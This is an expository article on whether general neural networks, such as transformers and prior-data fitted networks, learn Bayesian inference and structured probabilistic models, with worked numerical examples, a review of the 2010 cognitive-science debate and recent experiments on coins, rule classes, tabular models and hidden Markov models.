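# Can large neural networks learn structured probabilistic models and inference without having them built in?

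## What the question asks, and how it arose

A structured probabilistic model describes how hidden causes produce what people observe. It consists of separate parts with definite relations between them, and it assigns a probability to every outcome. The parts may form a family tree of species, a graph of diseases and symptoms, a grammar or a computer program. Inference is reasoning from the observations back to the causes. Cognitive scientists have used these models to explain how a child can learn the meaning of a word, or a causal relation, from a few examples.

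An artificial neural network starts with no such parts. It is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training gradually changes until the outputs fit the training examples. Some researchers in cognitive science and AI think a designer has to put the structure of a domain into a learner for it to generalise as people do. Others think a general network can learn a good enough approximation from data. The dispute is older than today's language models, and it is partly about what "learn" and "built in" mean. This is easiest to see in an example small enough to work through by hand.

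### Rain, sprinkler and wet grass

Suppose it rains on 20% of nights, and a timer runs the lawn sprinkler on 30% of nights, whatever the weather. In the morning, the probability that the grass is wet is 0.9 if only one of the two happened, 1 if both did, and 0 if neither did. This is a complete generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce data and gives a probability for each outcome. As a graph, it has three nodes, with arrows from rain to grass and from sprinkler to grass, but none between rain and sprinkler because neither affects the other.

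Now someone looks out of the window and sees wet grass. The prior is the probability of each combination of causes before that glance. The likelihood is the probability of wet grass if that combination were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total over all combinations:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

Here h is one hypothesis about the causes, d is the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′. The result is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

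| Causes | Prior | Likelihood of wet grass | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.060 | 15% |
| Rain only | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 | 31% |
| Sprinkler only | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 | 54% |
| Neither | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Adding the two rows with rain gives a 46% probability of rain, up from 20%. If the observer then learns that the sprinkler ran, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability of rain falls to 0.060/0.276, about 22%. The sprinkler already explains the wet grass, so the wet grass is weaker evidence of rain. A learner that had only picked up "wet grass goes with rain" would miss this drop.

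The posterior also yields predictions. Say the street, which the sprinkler cannot reach, is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 otherwise. Averaging over the hidden causes, weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives the probability that the street is wet as 0.46 × 0.9 + 0.54 × 0.1, or about 47%. This is the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation. It will be important later because language models are trained to predict the next observation.

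The arrows carry information that a table of co-occurrences lacks. If a neighbour wets the lawn with a hose, the wet grass is no longer evidence about the weather, and the probability of rain stays at 20%. Missing arrows also reduce how many numbers the model needs. A full table for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 entries, but if no variable depends directly on more than three others, 80 numbers are enough. Inference can still take a lot of computation, since the sum in Bayes' rule doubles in length with each additional yes-or-no cause, and people mostly use approximations for realistic models.

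### Three claims about a trained network

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the type behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of symbols and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at each position. Every layer reads from and adds to this vector, which is called the residual stream. Within each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a small network works on each position separately. The transformer outputs a probability for each possible next symbol. To test whether some quantity is present in the residual stream, researchers fit a linear probe, a linear map from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) to that quantity.

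The usual measure for comparing probability distributions is the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions agree. In the garden example, the exact posterior probability of rain is 46%. A network that estimated 40% would have a divergence of 0.008 (in natural logarithms), and one that ignored the grass and stayed at 20% would have a divergence of 0.17.

Suppose a researcher trains a transformer on records of wet and dry lawns and streets from thousands of gardens, with no mention of rain, and it gives a 47% probability that the street is wet. The modest conclusion is that its outputs match those of the structured model. That is a real achievement if it holds for combinations absent from the training records, but a stored table of answers would also match the structured model on familiar combinations, and a garden has few enough cases for such a table to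 be practical.

A stronger claim is that the activations encode the structured model's hidden variables. A linear probe would then recover the probability of rain from the residual stream, even though rain never appeared in the data. But the network may encode this probability without using it. The strongest claim is that the network reaches its 47% by steps that correspond to exact or approximate inference, combining a prior with a likelihood and averaging over causes. Evidence for this has to come from intervening on the network, by changing the encoded probability of rain and checking whether the prediction for the street moves by the amount the structured model requires.

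### Where structure can sit

"Built in" also needs a careful definition, because a designer's knowledge can enter a learner in four places. The most obvious is a domain model written by hand, where someone draws the garden graph and learning only fills in the numbers.

Structure can also be built into the general architecture. Attention lets any position draw on any earlier one, which makes some functions easier to learn than others, but it contains nothing specific to lawns or weather. Structure can also come from the initial weights. These are usually random, but training on many related tasks (meta-learning) can leave a network with weights that let it learn a new task of the same family from only a few examples. Such a network starts out strongly biased toward some solutions, and inspecting its architecture would not reveal this.

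The last place structure can enter is the training data, where it is easy to overlook. If the researcher samples a million imaginary gardens from the graph and trains a network on those, the data carries a structure that somebody wrote, even though nobody built it into the network. Ordinary text also carries existing structure, though less tidily, since the people who produced it already had grammars, categories and beliefs about causes.

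All four are sources of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner that generalises has some inductive bias, so the useful questions about any result are how specific the bias was and which of the four sources it came from.

### The exchange of 2010

In 2010 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published a pair of opinion articles defending the two opposing traditions, each accompanied by a reply to the other. In *Probabilistic models of cognition*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues use David Marr's three levels of explanation: the problem a mind has to solve and its ideal solution, the algorithm that produces the solution, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. They start at the first level and work down. In their view, most of cognition is induction from partial evidence, and probability theory specifies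 the ideal solution.

Their main example concerns how people extend a new property from some cases to others. Participants learned that horses, cows and dolphins, say, have a property, and judged whether all mammals have it. A probabilistic model over a tree of species predicted the judgements better than one over a two-dimensional space. When the question was about artefacts buried under American cities, the spatial model did better. A probabilistic framework can hold either representation and use the data to choose between them. They thought that connectionists, who study cognition through networks of neuron-like units, had committed in advance to a single format, graded patterns without explicit structure. They also thought that explicit structure was needed for learning from what people say. A child who hears that dolphins are mammals and not fish can move dolphins to another branch of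 the tree and change many expectations at once, but there is no obvious way to rewire a network after one sentence.

McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, in *Letting structure emerge*, reject the starting point. They regard trees, grammars and hypotheses as abstractions that are "occasionally useful but often misleading", with no real basis in the processes that produce thought. They compare the structure seen in thought to an anthill, which can run metres deep with elaborate passages although no ant has a plan of it. Ants shift grains of earth when certain gases build up, and the architecture is a by-product. Human categories also look less crisp when examined closely. Speakers pronounce almost no "t" in "softly" and rather more of one in "swiftly", so even the units a structured model would compute over are matters of degree. And a tree of animals cannot easily represent the properties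 that predatory birds, fish and mammals share across its branches.

Their most concrete case against explanation by hypotheses comes from infants. At eight to ten months, babies who have repeatedly found a toy in one place keep reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. The traditional account is that they don't believe that objects exist independently of their actions. But the error also occurs when there is no toy, and it can disappear when the experimenter changes the baby's posture between trials. A model of how reaching movements build up and leave traces predicted both results. This is good evidence that this belief-based account was wrong, but weaker evidence against such accounts in general, since nobody had worked out a structured probabilistic model of the task.

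For semantic knowledge, McClelland and colleagues point to a small network that takes an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and learns to output "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". It first learns to separate plants from animals and then to separate kinds of animal, an order that Saxe and colleagues later derived mathematically. Along the way it makes childlike mistakes, such as calling a goat "dog" for a while when dogs are common in its training data. Nobody gave the network a tree of categories, and its biases came only from its architecture and learning procedure.

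The space of all possible weights could be called a network's hypothesis space. Griffiths and colleagues embraced this comparison, writing that all models build in a hypothesis space and that probabilistic models merely make it explicit. They also described ordinary network training in Bayesian terms: the error on the data corresponds to a negative log likelihood, a preference for small weights to a prior, and gradient descent (changing each weight in the direction that reduces the error) to a search for a local peak of the posterior. McClelland and colleagues thought the likeness superficial. They argued that a network isn't limited to a fixed list of structure types, so it can represent a domain that fits none of them. It never chooses one structure over another and may settle on a blend. It also refines its weights a little with each experience, whereas a structured learner may have to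 search for the structure that best fits everything it has seen.

The two camps were closer on one point than their titles suggest. Griffiths and colleagues say that a Bayesian account of what people do doesn't require the brain to hold explicit hypotheses or explicitly use Bayes' rule. They claim only that the outputs match, and leave encoding and computation open. Their dolphin example fits this position a little awkwardly, because it relies on explicit categories that a sentence can rearrange. McClelland and colleagues challenged that example, replying that people can memorise an odd fact in a moment but take years to reorganise what they know about animals.

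Neither article could settle the question, because the networks of the time were small and much of the argument was about human minds, whose internal representations are hard to observe. Griffiths and colleagues could also point to engineering, since structured statistical models then led the field in language processing. They lost that support when neural networks took the lead, and in 2025 Griffiths, with other co-authors, reopened the question of symbols.

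### Built in by degrees

The model that both sides had in view is a good specimen of built-in structure. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, wanted an algorithm that could find out what kind of organisation a domain has, as Linnaeus did when he arranged species in a hierarchy. They supplied it with a graph grammar, a set of rewriting rules that generate graphs of a given form. A rule for chains, applied again and again, splits a node in two and links the halves in a line, and other rules yield trees, rings or grids. The algorithm then looks for the form F and the particular graph S that are most probable given the data D:

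P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) P(S | F) P(F)

The likelihood P(D | S) is high when neighbours in the graph tend to share features. Given a table of animals and their properties, the algorithm chose a tree. It chose a chain for the votes of Supreme Court justices and separate clusters for friendships among prisoners. This was a discovery in the sense that nobody specified which form went with which data. But all the forms were supplied in advance, so the algorithm had to fit the nearest one to a domain that matched none of them.

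Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, took the list of forms away. They noticed that trees, rings, chains and grids have one thing in common: they are sparse, with few links for their number of nodes. So they allowed every possible pattern of links and put a price on each link:

P(S) ∝ exp(−β × number of links)

With β at 6, the value in most of the simulations, one more link lowers the prior by a factor of about 400, so a link is kept only if it makes the observed features more than about 400 times as probable. The likelihood stayed much the same as before.

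With this weaker bias, the method produced the colour circle from people's similarity ratings of 14 spectral colours. Kemp and Tenenbaum had needed to provide that ring as an option. The 13 justices formed nearly a chain from liberal to conservative, with a few extra links among the conservatives. The 33 animals, described by 102 features, formed a tree-like backbone of insects, fish, birds and mammals, with links across the branches that placed the aquatic mammals near the fish and the penguin. McClelland and colleagues had complained that a tree leaves out exceptions of this sort. In the voting records of 98 US senators, the method found two parties with complex internal structure, thinly connected through a few moderates, a form that was not among the earlier model's options.

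Lake and colleagues then returned to the judgements about mammals and cities. They compared how well four representations predicted the strength people saw in each argument. The entries below are correlations with the human rankings.

| Representation | Conclusion "horse" | "All mammals" | Minneapolis | Houston | All large cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse graph | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
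| Tree | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Two-dimensional space | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Raw similarities, no structure | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The sparse graph does about as well as the tree on mammals and falls between the tree and the space on cities. So one general bias achieves much of what had seemed to need two tailored forms. This conclusion needs some caution, though, because the best predictor for cities, shown in the last row, had no explicit structure. That result is less surprising than it may seem, since the similarities came from maps that participants had drawn.

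The mammal results also illustrate the gap between outputs and encoding, because two quite different internal structures predicted nearly the same behaviour. When Lake and colleagues lowered β to 1, the method returned a dense graph that is hard to interpret and looks nothing like a tree, yet it predicted the human rankings about equally well, at 0.94 and 0.87. A tree is therefore sufficient to explain the judgements but not necessary.

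The weaker bias had drawbacks. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered rings exactly in every run and grids in nearly every run, but it never recovered a chain exactly, because merging the objects at the ends saved a link. It also does not label the structures it finds, so the reader has to recognise that the graph it produces for colours is a ring. Lake and colleagues also set β by hand, raising it to 18 for the two largest data sets, and they had no general rule for choosing it.

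The design also retained a fair amount of structure. The output had to be a graph, each object had to belong to exactly one cluster, and neighbours had to resemble each other. But the model learned the trees and rings from data, guided by a general preference for few links, instead of choosing them from a designer's list. A large neural network has even less domain structure built in, since its specification includes no graph or clusters. However, Lake and colleagues searched directly for the best graph, with an explicit penalty on links, and left open how neural circuits might approximate such a search. A neural network only adjusts its weights gradually in response to prediction errors, and it takes a separate argument to show why this should lead to inference close to Bayes' rule.

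## Why training on prediction pushes a network towards Bayesian answers

Suppose a researcher generates 1.1 million records of eleven coin tosses each. For each record, she draws a new coin whose bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A network that is never given the biases reads the first ten tosses of each record and outputs a probability that the eleventh will be heads.

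With coins drawn this way, every number of heads from zero to ten is equally common in the first ten tosses, so about 100,000 of the records have exactly seven. In about 66,700 of those, the next toss is also heads. The order of the tosses carries no information about the coin, so a network's best prediction for every record in this group is 0.667. Bayes' rule gives the same number, since updating a uniform prior over the bias on seven heads and three tails gives a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) for another head. A network can therefore learn the Bayesian answer just by matching the frequencies in its training data.

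### How the loss divides

The match is exact because of the penalty researchers use in training, called log loss. The penalty is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the outcome that occurred. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the penalty for an answer of 0.667 is 0.58 if the next toss is heads and 1.58 if it is tails. Over the 100,000 records, this averages 0.918 bits per prediction. Answering 0.7, the raw frequency of heads, would raise the average to 0.922.

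In general, let θ stand for the task (here the coin's bias), D for the data the network has seen in its input, and y for the next outcome. Training draws θ from a prior and then draws D and y from θ. The outcomes that follow one particular D in the training data have the distribution

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

which is the posterior predictive. If the network outputs q(y | D), its average loss on that D is

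−Σ p(y | D) log q(y | D) = −Σ p(y | D) log p(y | D) + Σ p(y | D) log [p(y | D) / q(y | D)]

The first term on the right is the entropy H of the next outcome, the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal observer. The second is the KL divergence from the posterior predictive to the network's output. Averaging over everything the network may see gives

expected loss = E[H(p(· | D))] + E[KL(p(· | D) ‖ q(· | D))]

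Training can't change the entropy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the network outputs the posterior predictive for every input that can occur. In the coin example the entropy is 0.918 bits, and a network that answers 0.7 has a divergence of 0.004 bits. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) prove the result for predictions on tables of data in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* Feder and Urbanke (2026) state it for sequences in *Learning Source Structure*. Both are preprints from October 2026, but the result is older.

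For any stream of data, the best predictor under log loss is the true distribution of what comes next given what came before. When the data are generated by drawing a hidden task and then sampling from it, that distribution is the Bayesian posterior predictive.

This argument describes the best possible network. A real network comes close only if it has the capacity to represent the posterior predictive and gradient descent finds suitable weights. For some problems, calculating the posterior predictive takes more computation than a single pass allows. The test data must also come from the same prior as the training data. The training data determines that prior, so if the researcher had reused a short list of coins, the ideal network would recognise coins from the list. Because the divergence is an average over training inputs, a network can also be badly wrong on a rare input with almost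 no increase in its loss. Even a perfect score would establish only the modest claim that the network's outputs match the Bayesian answers.

### The prior comes from the data

A second researcher trains an identical network on different coins. Half of her coins have a bias of 0.5 and half have a bias of 0.8. A particular sequence with seven heads and three tails has probability 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098, with the fair coin and 0.8⁷ × 0.2³, or 0.00168, with the 0.8 coin. The posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is therefore 0.632, and the probability that the next flip is heads is 0.368 × 0.5 + 0.632 × 0.8, or about 0.690.

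| Coins in the training data | Next head, after 7 heads in 10 | Next head, after 70 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Bias 0.5 or 0.8, equally likely | 0.690 | 0.799 |

The two networks have the same architecture and loss and receive the same tosses as input, so their different answers come entirely from the training data. Neither prior could be found by inspecting the networks' design alone. The last column also shows what happens when the test coin is not one of the training coins. If its real bias is 0.7, more tosses move the first network's answer closer to 0.7 and the second network's further away, because 0.8 fits the tosses better than the only other bias the second network's prior allows.

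Feder and Urbanke ran nearly this experiment. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly, then tested both on the same sequences from coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors was 2.290 bits. Both figures had a standard error of 0.015 bits.

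They also propose how a transformer could do this. The ideal prediction depends only on the numbers of heads and tails. Attention can collect these counts, and the small network in each layer can learn to turn them into a probability. With the uniform prior, this probability is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). With the 0.5 and 0.8 coins, each head adds 0.47 to the log odds of the 0.8 coin and each tail subtracts 0.92, so a weighted sum followed by an S-shaped curve is enough. A network can easily approximate both functions. But this mechanism is only a proposal, and Feder and Urbanke say that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

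The feedback in all these examples is a single outcome, heads or tails, never a probability. This kind of learning had already interested neuroscientists, since an animal learning a task doesn't get the correct posterior as feedback either. Earlier models of how neurons might perform Bayesian inference used circuits designed by hand for each task or were trained on explicitly probabilistic targets. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained small, ordinary networks on nine standard perceptual tasks and gave them only the true value or category after each trial. In one task, the network receives two noisy cues about the same quantity and must weight each by its reliability, which varies from trial to trial. The networks came close to the Bayesian optimum in all nine tasks. Reference models that ignored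 reliability did much worse wherever reliability mattered.

For tasks with a continuous answer, Orhan and Ma trained networks on squared error, which is minimized by the posterior mean and doesn't require a network to represent the posterior's width. To test whether a network represented it anyway, they froze the trained hidden layer and inserted it into a larger network that had to combine the original two cues with a third. The larger network could do this well only if the hidden layer had kept some information about the uncertainty, and it performed nearly optimally.

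Orhan and Ma also trained a network on just 50 examples in which the two cues were always equally reliable. When they tested it with one cue up to five times as strong as the other, the network shifted its weighting in the right direction, with an error 10.9% above the optimum. The log-loss argument can't explain this result, because the test conditions were absent from training. They attribute it partly to the task, whose correct answer stays the same when both cues become stronger together, and partly to the network's inductive biases.

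### Averaging over possible structures

A coin has a known structure with one missing number. The harder case for the tradition that favours built-in models is a learner that doesn't know the structure either. The derivation still applies, because θ can include the structure S as well as its numbers. The ideal prediction becomes an average:

p(y | D) = Σ p(S | D) p(y | S, D)

Kemp and Tenenbaum's algorithm searched for the single most probable form, whereas the ideal predictor under log loss keeps all the candidate forms and weights each by its posterior probability.

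In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, a July 2026 preprint, Dalal, Misra and Parekh built a case in which these weights are easy to calculate. A program chooses with equal probability between two classes of rule on the numbers 0 to 15. One class contains the 16 rotations, which add a fixed amount to every number and wrap round at 16. The other contains all of the one-to-one rules, about 20 trillion. The program then picks a rule from the chosen class and shows the network examples of it, and the network has to predict the output for a new input.

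Suppose the first example is 3 → 7. Both classes gave this output a probability of 1/16, so it is no evidence for either. The second example is 10 → 14, which fits the same shift of 4. Under a rotation this output was certain, while under an arbitrary rule it had a 1 in 15 chance, because 15 outputs were still unused. The odds are now 15 to 1 for a rotation, a probability of 94%. For the next input, the ideal predictor gives 94.2% to the shifted answer and splits the rest among the 13 other unused outputs. A third fitting example multiplies the odds by 14, raising the probability of a rotation to 99.5%. This preference for simple rules doesn't have to be added, because the larger class spreads its probability over far more possibilities and so gains less when one particular pattern appears.

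A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned to do this fairly well. The class probabilities implied by its outputs differed from the exact ones by 0.04 on average, and the entropy of its predictions was off by 0.12 bits. With 25 million parameters, the entropy error fell to 0.008 bits. When an example contradicted the rotation, the network dropped that hypothesis in one step. Progress was uneven in the one training run that Dalal and colleagues describe in detail. Without a warm-up schedule, the network spent 80,000 steps on a plateau, during which it learned only to rule out used outputs.

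The network failed on the same task when Dalal and colleagues gave the numbers new arbitrary labels in every sequence, with a header that listed their order. An ideal Bayesian predictor would be unaffected, since the header contains all the information it needs. The network never learned to identify rotations. Its entropy error was 1.28 bits, and still 1.17 bits with 316 million parameters. Arbitrary labels alone didn't cause the failure, because the error was 0.009 bits when the labels stayed the same across sequences. Reading the header wasn't the problem either, because a network trained only to decode the header did so perfectly. A separate network that had to decode the labels and also do the addition reached 18.6% accuracy, against 6.25% for guessing.

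The loss function has the same Bayesian optimum in both versions of the task. Since more parameters made so little difference, the more likely explanation is that gradient descent didn't find weights that combine the two steps.

The network could still use other kinds of structure after the relabelling. In one, every symbol has a partner and the rule swaps the two, so applying it twice returns the original. This can be checked without arithmetic by comparing the current input with an earlier output, which suits attention well. The network's entropy error was 0.011 bits with fixed numbers and 0.009 bits with labels that changed in every sequence. It could also tell swaps from rules that cycle symbols in groups of three. Neither of those classes contains the other, so choosing the smaller class until something contradicts it would not have been enough to tell them apart.

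#### Structure in sequences

Feder and Urbanke's other sources are closer to the structure a designer might otherwise build in. In one, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values, one with two states and the other with eight, which change over time independently. A random table, redrawn for every sequence, assigns pairs to symbols. A predictor that works out the pairing has to estimate 4 + 64 transition probabilities, compared with 256 for one that treats the 16 symbols as unrelated.

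Regret is the number of extra bits per prediction compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The results below give the regret after 1,024 symbols.

| Predictor | Regret (bits) |
|---|---|
| Exact Bayes that ignores the pairing | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers, two runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Exact Bayes that infers the pairing | 0.038 |

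The small networks did no better than a method that didn't use the structure, while the large ones almost matched one that did. Feder and Urbanke also gave the larger networks more training, so their better results could be due to depth, data or both.

Low regret alone might mean only that the networks are good predictors in general, so tests in which exact Bayes does badly are more informative. Feder and Urbanke trained a network on sequences with 64 distinct symbols and a fixed pairing, then scrambled the labels at test time so that the pairs no longer changed independently. From the prior alone, they calculated that in one setting a predictor that assumes independent pairs would have a regret of 2.237 bits however long the sequence ran. After 1,024 symbols, exact Bayes had a regret of 2.299 bits and the transformer had 2.309. So the network had learned the assumption of independence, including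 the errors it causes when it is false.

When they replaced both hidden processes after 256 symbols, the extra regret at symbol 1,024 was 0.350 bits, compared with a predicted 0.345, which is twice the extra regret from replacing one. This should happen if the network keeps the two processes separate, but they point out that any predictor that handles them separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

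Another test looked at predictions after a symbol's first appearance in a sequence, when the network has not yet seen what follows it. In one family of sources, all symbols share an unknown preference for certain successors, so what followed other symbols is informative. Networks trained on this family used that information and came within 0.015 bits of exact Bayes. In another family there is no shared preference, and a network trained on it correctly made nearly uniform predictions. Feder and Urbanke also mixed three families in one training set, so the network had to infer which family a sequence came from. Four-layer networks came within about 0.005 bits of the ideal average after four symbols.

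These are good matches, and a network could easily have failed several of the predictions. However, the sources are synthetic and have at most 64 symbols, and the largest network had 26 million parameters.

### Prior-data fitted networks

Some researchers have turned the log-loss argument into a working method. A conventional Bayesian analysis starts afresh with every dataset, and the computation can take a long time. In amortised inference, researchers do most of the computation in advance by training a network once. The network then produces approximate posteriors for each new dataset in a single pass. A prior-data fitted network applies this approach to the posterior predictive. Hülskamp and colleagues credit prior-data fitted networks to Müller and colleagues (2021).

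1. A researcher writes a program that generates random data-generating processes. This program is the prior. A common choice is a random causal graph in which each variable is a noisy function of the variables that point to it.
2. The program draws one process and produces a synthetic table from it, with a column chosen as the target.
3. The network reads most of the rows complete, plus one row without its target value, and outputs a probability for each possible value.
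4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss on the missing value.
5. The program draws a new process, and the cycle repeats over a very large number of tables.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real table with some known and some unknown targets, and the network predicts the unknown ones by in-context learning. The garden in the first section would be one draw from such a prior, and the network trains on many others, with different graphs and probabilities.

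The priors used to train these networks would be awkward to handle any other way. Statisticians often choose priors because they make the mathematics tractable (Simeone and Romano, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*), but here the designer only needs a program that can produce samples, and never has to write down a likelihood or a posterior.

The best-known line of these networks is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. It began with small classification problems. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a version for tables with up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, about 20 times as many cells as its predecessor could take. *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists uses that include classifying epileptic seizures from brain recordings, predicting disease from gut bacteria and filling in missing data. That version handles up to a million training rows, and its developers claim that in a single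 pass it beats every other model on TabArena, the field's usual set of test tables. Jäger, Erickson and colleagues document the current version, from September 2026, in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

The synthetic training data makes these results more informative than they would be for a language model. TabPFN-3's developers trained it only on tables from their own prior, so it can't have memorised the real tables in the test. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) makes the same point about earnings forecasts. A language model's training data may include a company's results for the year being forecast, but the synthetic tables used to train TabFM, a Google network, can't. In Huang's test, TabFM predicted changes in earnings more accurately than a fine-tuned language model and several methods based on decision trees. The test covered a single task, and Huang doesn't expect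 one class of model to perform best on every task.

Success on real tables is only indirect evidence about Bayesian inference, because it depends both on how well the prior suits real data and on how closely the network approximates the posterior predictive distribution. A high score alone isn't enough to separate these two factors.

### From predictions to hidden causes

Scientists often care more about the hidden quantities behind the data, such as the effect of a dose or the number of clusters in a population, than about the next observation. The standard way to get a full posterior over these quantities is sampling. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does this with a long random walk that visits each region of possible values in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational methods are faster, but they approximate the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions,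 so they can be far off if nothing in that family resembles the true posterior.

Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to produce samples from the full posterior in context. Each training example pairs a synthetic dataset with the hidden values that generated it. One part of the network reads the dataset, and another transforms random noise, in small steps, into a set of hidden values. The training loss differs from log loss, but it also requires only samples of hidden values and data together, so the researchers never have to compute a true posterior.

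They applied this to several standard statistical models: generalised linear models, which extend ordinary regression; Gaussian mixtures, which divide data into clusters; and factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden variables. On synthetic and real datasets, the networks' samples were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an efficient form of MCMC, and better than those from several variational methods. The paper appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

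These experiments are strong evidence that a general network can learn the map from data to a complicated posterior over hidden causes. But the training data included the hidden values, and a researcher had specified the statistical model they belong to. In the garden example, the word "rain" never appeared in the records, and these experiments don't show whether a network would represent the rain anyway.

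### How close the approximation is

Until recently there was little direct evidence that prior-data fitted networks match the posteriors they are supposed to approximate. According to Hülskamp and colleagues, earlier comparisons used small problems with few variables, and the MCMC reference sometimes did worse than the network it was used to check.

They separate three sources of error, which the coins can illustrate. First, the bias is still uncertain after ten tosses, even with exact Bayesian inference, and only more tosses would help. Second, the real coins may differ from the training coins, as the 0.7 coin above does. Third, the network's output may differ from the posterior predictive. This third source is the amortisation error, the expected KL divergence in the derivation, and is the only one that better training can reduce.

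To measure it, they needed a prior that was realistic but still allowed an accurate reference. They took the columns of their synthetic tables from the generator of TabICL, a leading tabular model, and produced the target using a small random neural network with two layers of 16 units each. For each table they ran 24 MCMC chains to approximate the true posterior predictive. MCMC remained slightly better than the trained network, but the gap was small at every table size they tried, and largest at sizes that had been uncommon in training.

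Nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive for the priors used in practice, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several networks in the same way on separate synthetic data and measured how often their top answers differed. If all the networks had reached the posterior predictive, they would always agree. Disagreement fell quickly at first and then levelled off at around 10,000 training tables. After that, much more data reduced it only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Making the networks six times as large reduced it from 7.5% to 5.9%. Agreement alone wouldn't prove much, because networks trained in the same way can share an error.

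The remaining differences from the Bayesian target were concentrated in a small share of the inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues think these are plausibly inputs that are rare under the prior. The derivation gives a reason to expect this, because the loss weights each input by how often it occurs. Averaging the outputs of separately trained networks helped. The average of eight full-size networks beat the typical member on all 51 real datasets they tested.

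### Someone still wrote the prior

A network that comes close to the Bayesian answer for a given prior is only as useful as that prior. In the theoretical preprint *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*, Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel (2026) consider an idealised network that outputs the exact posterior for a single quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment. The network is optimal on average over its prior. In a particular case, however, its posterior may converge slowly on the true value as data accumulates, because the answer also depends on other unknown functions, such as who tends to receive the treatment. Convergence can become slower as the prior becomes more diverse, so a designer who makes the prior as broad as possible, hoping to assume less, may end up with a network that needs more data. They propose changing the training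 labels or the prior itself to suit the quantity of interest.

Developers treat the prior as something to engineer. Kong's *Mitra-v2* (2026), an article on Amazon's tabular model, attributes the model's leading score among single models on TabArena to a broader mix of synthetic training data. Prior Labs trained the standard TabPFN-2.5 only on synthetic tables but also offers a variant trained further on real ones, so the people who collected those tables partly shaped that variant's prior.

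Prior-data fitted networks are trained on examples generated by a program that contains the causal graphs a designer would once have built into the learner. This is evidence that a network doesn't need explicit graphs in its architecture to make predictions like those of a structured model. It doesn't show that a network would find such structure in data that nobody had arranged to contain it.

The text used to train language models is the obvious example of such data. It was not generated by a program that first draws a hidden cause and then a document, and the documents on the internet are not independent draws from one stable source. Feder and Urbanke think the correspondence with Bayes should fail where training data lacks that stability, since there is then no ideal Bayesian predictor for the network to approach. The log-loss result still holds for text, so the best predictor is still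 the true distribution of the next word. But without a known prior, nobody can calculate that distribution or say in advance which hidden variables a good approximation would have to track.

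## How a network tracks hidden states as it reads a sequence

Each coin in the previous section kept the same bias for the whole record. In many sequences the hidden cause changes while the data arrive, as when a speaker moves to a new topic or a machine develops a fault. The simplest model of this is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. An ideal observer keeps a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. For small processes researchers can calculate the belief state exactly, so they know what to look for inside a trained network.

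### The update for one symbol

Suppose a process has two hidden states. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.3 in the second, and otherwise emits "0". After each symbol, it switches states with probability 0.1. An observer thinks both states are equally likely, then sees a "1".

1. Weigh each state by how well it explains the symbol: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.
2. Divide by the total, 0.55, to get 0.727 for the first state and 0.273 for the second.
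3. Apply the transition probabilities: 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682.

In general, if b(i) is the current probability of state i, E(x | i) the probability that state i emits symbol x, and T(i → j) the probability of moving from i to j, the new belief is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) E(x | i) T(i → j) / Σᵢ b(i) E(x | i)

The first two steps apply Bayes' rule, as in the garden example. The third moves the belief back towards even odds, because the state may have changed since it emitted the symbol. The result, 0.682, is the prior for the next symbol. The probability of another "1" is therefore 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641.

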